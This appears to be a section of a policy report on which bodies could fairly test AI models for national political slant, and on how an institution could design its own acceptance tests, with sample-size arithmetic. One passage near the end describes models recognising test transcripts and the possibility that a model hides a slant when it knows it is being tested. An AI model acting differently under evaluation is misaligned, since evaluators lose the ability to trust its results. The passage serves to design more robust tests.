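The obvious objection is that the evaluator belongs to a rival government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with party talking points, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measure also penalizes only agreement with Beijing. A model that contradicted Beijing on every question would get a perfect score, even on points where the UN's position is close to Beijing's, and a model that used the UN's own term,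 "Taiwan, Province of China", could appear to be repeating Chinese propaganda.

Politics can affect what a government publishes as well as what it tests. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

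CAISI's technical work still deserves some trust, partly because it has published results favorable to Chinese products. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. That assessment covers capability and security but has no section on state narratives, so CAISI's 2025 figures on slant may be its latest for a Chinese model. The developers have since replaced the models those figures describe.

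Adding evaluators from allied countries makes an assessment only a little more independent. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in 2026, and the official in Just Security noted that the United States and nine other governments, which do not include China, already share evaluation methods.

China also has a test. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 questions before they register a public chatbot. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These pass marks are precise, but the Chinese state decides which answers are acceptable, so the test has the same defect as CAISI's.

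### Researchers

Academics have done most of the work on disputes between states, and they usually publish enough detail for others to check it. Abboud and colleagues released their prompts, the models' replies, the AI judge's assessments and the human markers' scores. A sceptical government could rerun the whole study because every model in it is open-weight.

Independent researchers still have national ties. Abboud's team is at French and German universities and received grants from both governments and from Bavaria. Most of Waight's team, which traced Chinese state media in training data, works at American universities. These ties are not a reason to doubt the findings, but a diplomat who disliked the findings would point to the ties.

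Think tanks are more exposed to this complaint. *Hawkish AI?*, published by CSIS in Washington, tested DeepSeek-V3 on foreign-policy decisions such as deterrence and escalation, and called its tendency towards escalatory advice "troubling". CEPA, also in Washington, reported on an audit by Policy Genome that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, while some in Russian echoed the Kremlin. That is a good reason to test in Russian, but if a model distorted one answer in ten, a seven-question test would miss the problem nearly half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

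Academic researchers test a model once and publish the results, but an institution needs the same test repeated whenever its model changes.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks like a natural choice of evaluator, since it belongs to the UN and draws members from every region. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in February 2026. They serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

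But the panel does not test models. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it synthesises existing research, covers only non-military matters and does not set rules. A border clash would probably fall outside its remit.

The United States, one of the rivals, has also rejected the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank.

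Nationality is also a rough measure of balance. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) counted members of the UN's independent panel on AI by where they live in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*. The United States, China and Germany have two nationals each, but nine members live in the United States, four in Britain and two in China. Africa has eight members by nationality and three by residence. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identified one member as a senior director at Google DeepMind and another as a Microsoft scientist.

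The panel's funding and its members' interests have attracted the most criticism. Its preliminary report of July 2026 listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' individual interests. Members must declare their interests, but the declarations are not public. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The UN says the findings do not need UN approval.

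In September Byline Times (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These conflicts do not prove that anyone distorted a finding, but the courts' test of apparent bias does not require such proof. An institution that cited the panel as its independent tester would have to answer for those ties.

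The panel could still help by recommending a method for testing models for national slant. It can choose the subjects of its briefs, as it did with the one on open models and national capacity.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Eight more countries soon joined, including Iran and Vietnam. According to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced in November that China had ratified the agreement, and put the number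 of founding members at 38.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the European standards bodies' office in China, lists three priorities for WAICO: training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of them is testing models. RCC, which represents communications authorities in the former Soviet region, also lists harmonising technical standards. WAICO's council can set up working groups, so the organisation could take up testing later. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt China's.

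Neither the United States nor any European Union country is a member of the Shanghai organization. The US government would therefore give the organization's certificates as little weight as the Chinese government gives CAISI scores.

| Candidate | What it has tested | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Even-handedness, mostly on American politics | They mark their own products |
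| CAISI | Chinese models, for party narratives and security | It works for a rival of the country it tests |
| Universities and think tanks | Treatment of countries in disputes | Each sits in some country, and few repeat their tests |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing, since it reviews others' research | Washington voted against it, and members' interests are not public |
| WAICO | Nothing so far | Beijing founded and hosts it |

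A joint American and Chinese testing body seems unlikely soon. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position. Small technical agreements are possible, however, since the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. If institutions wanted a shared laboratory, Kenya would be worth considering because it belongs to both the American-backed group of ten governments and WAICO, and Nairobi hosts a UN headquarters.

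For now, an institution has to run the test itself, using researchers' methods, and make the test easy for both governments to check. The governments may never trust the institution, but they can examine its questions and repeat the test.

### Running an acceptance test

Companies often test complicated equipment themselves before accepting delivery, and governments have started to do the same with AI. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. A neutral institution can run smaller tests of its own, starting with the tasks it wants to give the model.

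Staff write the test questions from closed files and public statements, using invented places and dates. A mediation office might use 60 pairs of government statements to test summarising and several hundred questions about disputes. Another group's test results are a poor guide because the settings differ. Abboud and colleagues used no system prompt and turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could, whereas an office will normally use a system prompt and leave reasoning on.

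Evaluators should count a gap between the model's results in any two of the institution's working languages as a failure, even if the model treats both countries alike within each language. People should check the translations.

For each dispute, the institution needs at least one rater from each side and one from elsewhere. International arbitration often works similarly: each party names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Here, the governments should be able to object to a rater but not pick one, since UN staff may not take instructions from governments. People without government posts are the safest choice, given Ukraine's complaint about the Russian panel member. Raters first compare the model's texts with the countries' names hidden, to find unequal treatment. Then they see the names and mark whether each text is fair to both sides.

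Some raters may reject anything that doesn't favour their own side. To detect this, staff can mix in human-written summaries that both governments accepted at the time. If a rater rejects those as often as the model's, the rater is probably biased.

Some test items have to stay unpublished, because a vendor could otherwise tune its model to pass them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The two tests measure different skills, so familiarity with the public test may explain only part of the wider gap.

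Test questions are harder to keep secret when a vendor hosts the model, because after the first run the vendor's logs contain every question. The office should therefore replace used questions before the next test and publish the old ones. When the office hosts the model itself, it can reuse the same questions for years.

**Pass marks.** The institution should write these down before anyone sees a result, with the consequence of failing each one. Otherwise staff who already like the model will be tempted to explain a bad score away. This invented example is for a mediation office and two countries, A and B:

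| Check | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names in 200 translated sentences | Every name on the agreed list | 200 correct | Use it for translation |
| Refusals, 430 questions about each country | A gap of more than 5 points ruled out with 95% confidence | 26 refusals for A, 30 for B (gap between −2.4 and 4.2 points) | Use it to answer staff questions |
| 60 summaries | Each side's rater accepts at least 54 | A's rater accepts 57, B's accepts 49 | A person writes the summaries |

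A model passes the refusal check only if the test shows that the gap in refusal rates between countries is small enough. If the office had asked only 100 questions about each country and got refusal rates of 6% and 7%, the true gap could have been anywhere from about −6 to 8 points, and the model would have failed because the test was too small to rule out a large gap.

The office should repeat the test whenever the model, its host, the system prompt or the language changes. It should also announce a publication date in advance, so that nobody can withhold an awkward result, as happened with R1. It should publish the model's exact version, the failures and the raters' interests. The list of disputes can reveal which talks are under way, so the office should add a few disputes in which it has no role.

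### How many prompts to use

Suppose a model refuses 5% of questions about one country and 10% of questions about its rival. To find out how many questions would reveal this, the institution chooses two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is really there, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of questions per country is then

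n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.05 and 0.10, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 questions per country. Two countries need 860, and six languages need 5,160.

Smaller gaps take many more questions to detect: about 2,200 per country to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 7% one. Swapping the country names in each scenario can reduce the number needed, because each scenario then serves as its own comparison. If the model refuses only one of the two versions in 8% of pairs, and that version is usually about the same country, about 250 pairs are enough to detect the original five-point gap.

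The questions must also differ in more than wording. If an office writes 43 scenarios and words each in ten ways, the ten answers to each scenario will resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.2 between those answers, the 430 questions provide only about as much information as 154 independent ones (430 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Abboud and colleagues allowed for this by basing their confidence intervals on scenarios instead of individual answers.

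### How a good score can mislead

Few offices can pay people to read thousands of answers, so an AI judge will usually do part of the marking. Abboud and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with two people who marked 50 pairs of answers without seeing its scores. On the randomly chosen half, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81. Claude did considerably worse on the difficult pairs, which the researchers had picked for maximum disagreement.

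The choice of AI judge can decide whether a model passes. The study's second judge, GLM-4.7, gave disparity scores 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's. Google's Gemma averaged 2.95 with Claude as the judge, which would pass a limit of 4, but it would score at least 4.47 with GLM-4.7 and fail. An institution should set its pass mark for one fixed version of the judge, check a random sample of the judge's scores against those of its human raters, and send the hardest cases to people.

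A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at it. Nobody appears to have shown that a model hides a national slant when it recognises a test, but there is a precedent in the car industry, where Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory conditions and cleaned up the exhaust only then.

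A test is harder to recognise when its items come from real work and are sent through ordinary staff accounts. The office can also check the model after it goes into service. Each month, staff can take 100 real requests on public material, swap the countries' names and run both versions. If the gap between the two sets of answers is clearly wider than in the acceptance test, that test was not a good guide to how the model behaves in service.

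Out-of-date versions are a more common problem. A vendor can update a hosted model overnight under the same name, and a downloaded model can behave differently on another service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that results might differ on the developer's service or another company's, especially on security. A short weekly check catches many of these changes. If an update alters the substance of one answer in 20, a fixed set of 60 questions has about a 95% chance of producing at least one altered answer. Staff need to run the set several times beforehand to learn how much the answers vary without any update.

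Averages can hide a failure in the one dispute that matters. Suppose a model treats both sides alike in 14 disputes, but in the fifteenth it refuses 30 more questions per 100 about one side than about the other. Its average gap is two points, within a limit of five. Real models also treat some disputes less evenly than others. In Abboud and colleagues' study, the larger Qwen model's disparity was 2.43 points higher on scenarios involving China than on the other contested pairs, while no model outside the Qwen family differed by more than 0.55. Across all the models, disparity was highest for China and Taiwan (5.33) and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89).

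The institution should therefore set a pass mark for each dispute. But with 15 disputes and a 5% false-positive rate for each, even an even-handed model has about a 54% chance of showing a significant gap in at least one. Staff can retest any dispute that fails, using new questions from the reserve, and reject the model for that dispute only if it fails again. This cuts the chance of any false rejection to about 4%, but it also makes real gaps easier to miss. If each test has 80% power, both will detect a real gap only 64% of the time. For a dispute the office is mediating, keeping the model out after the first failure is safer.
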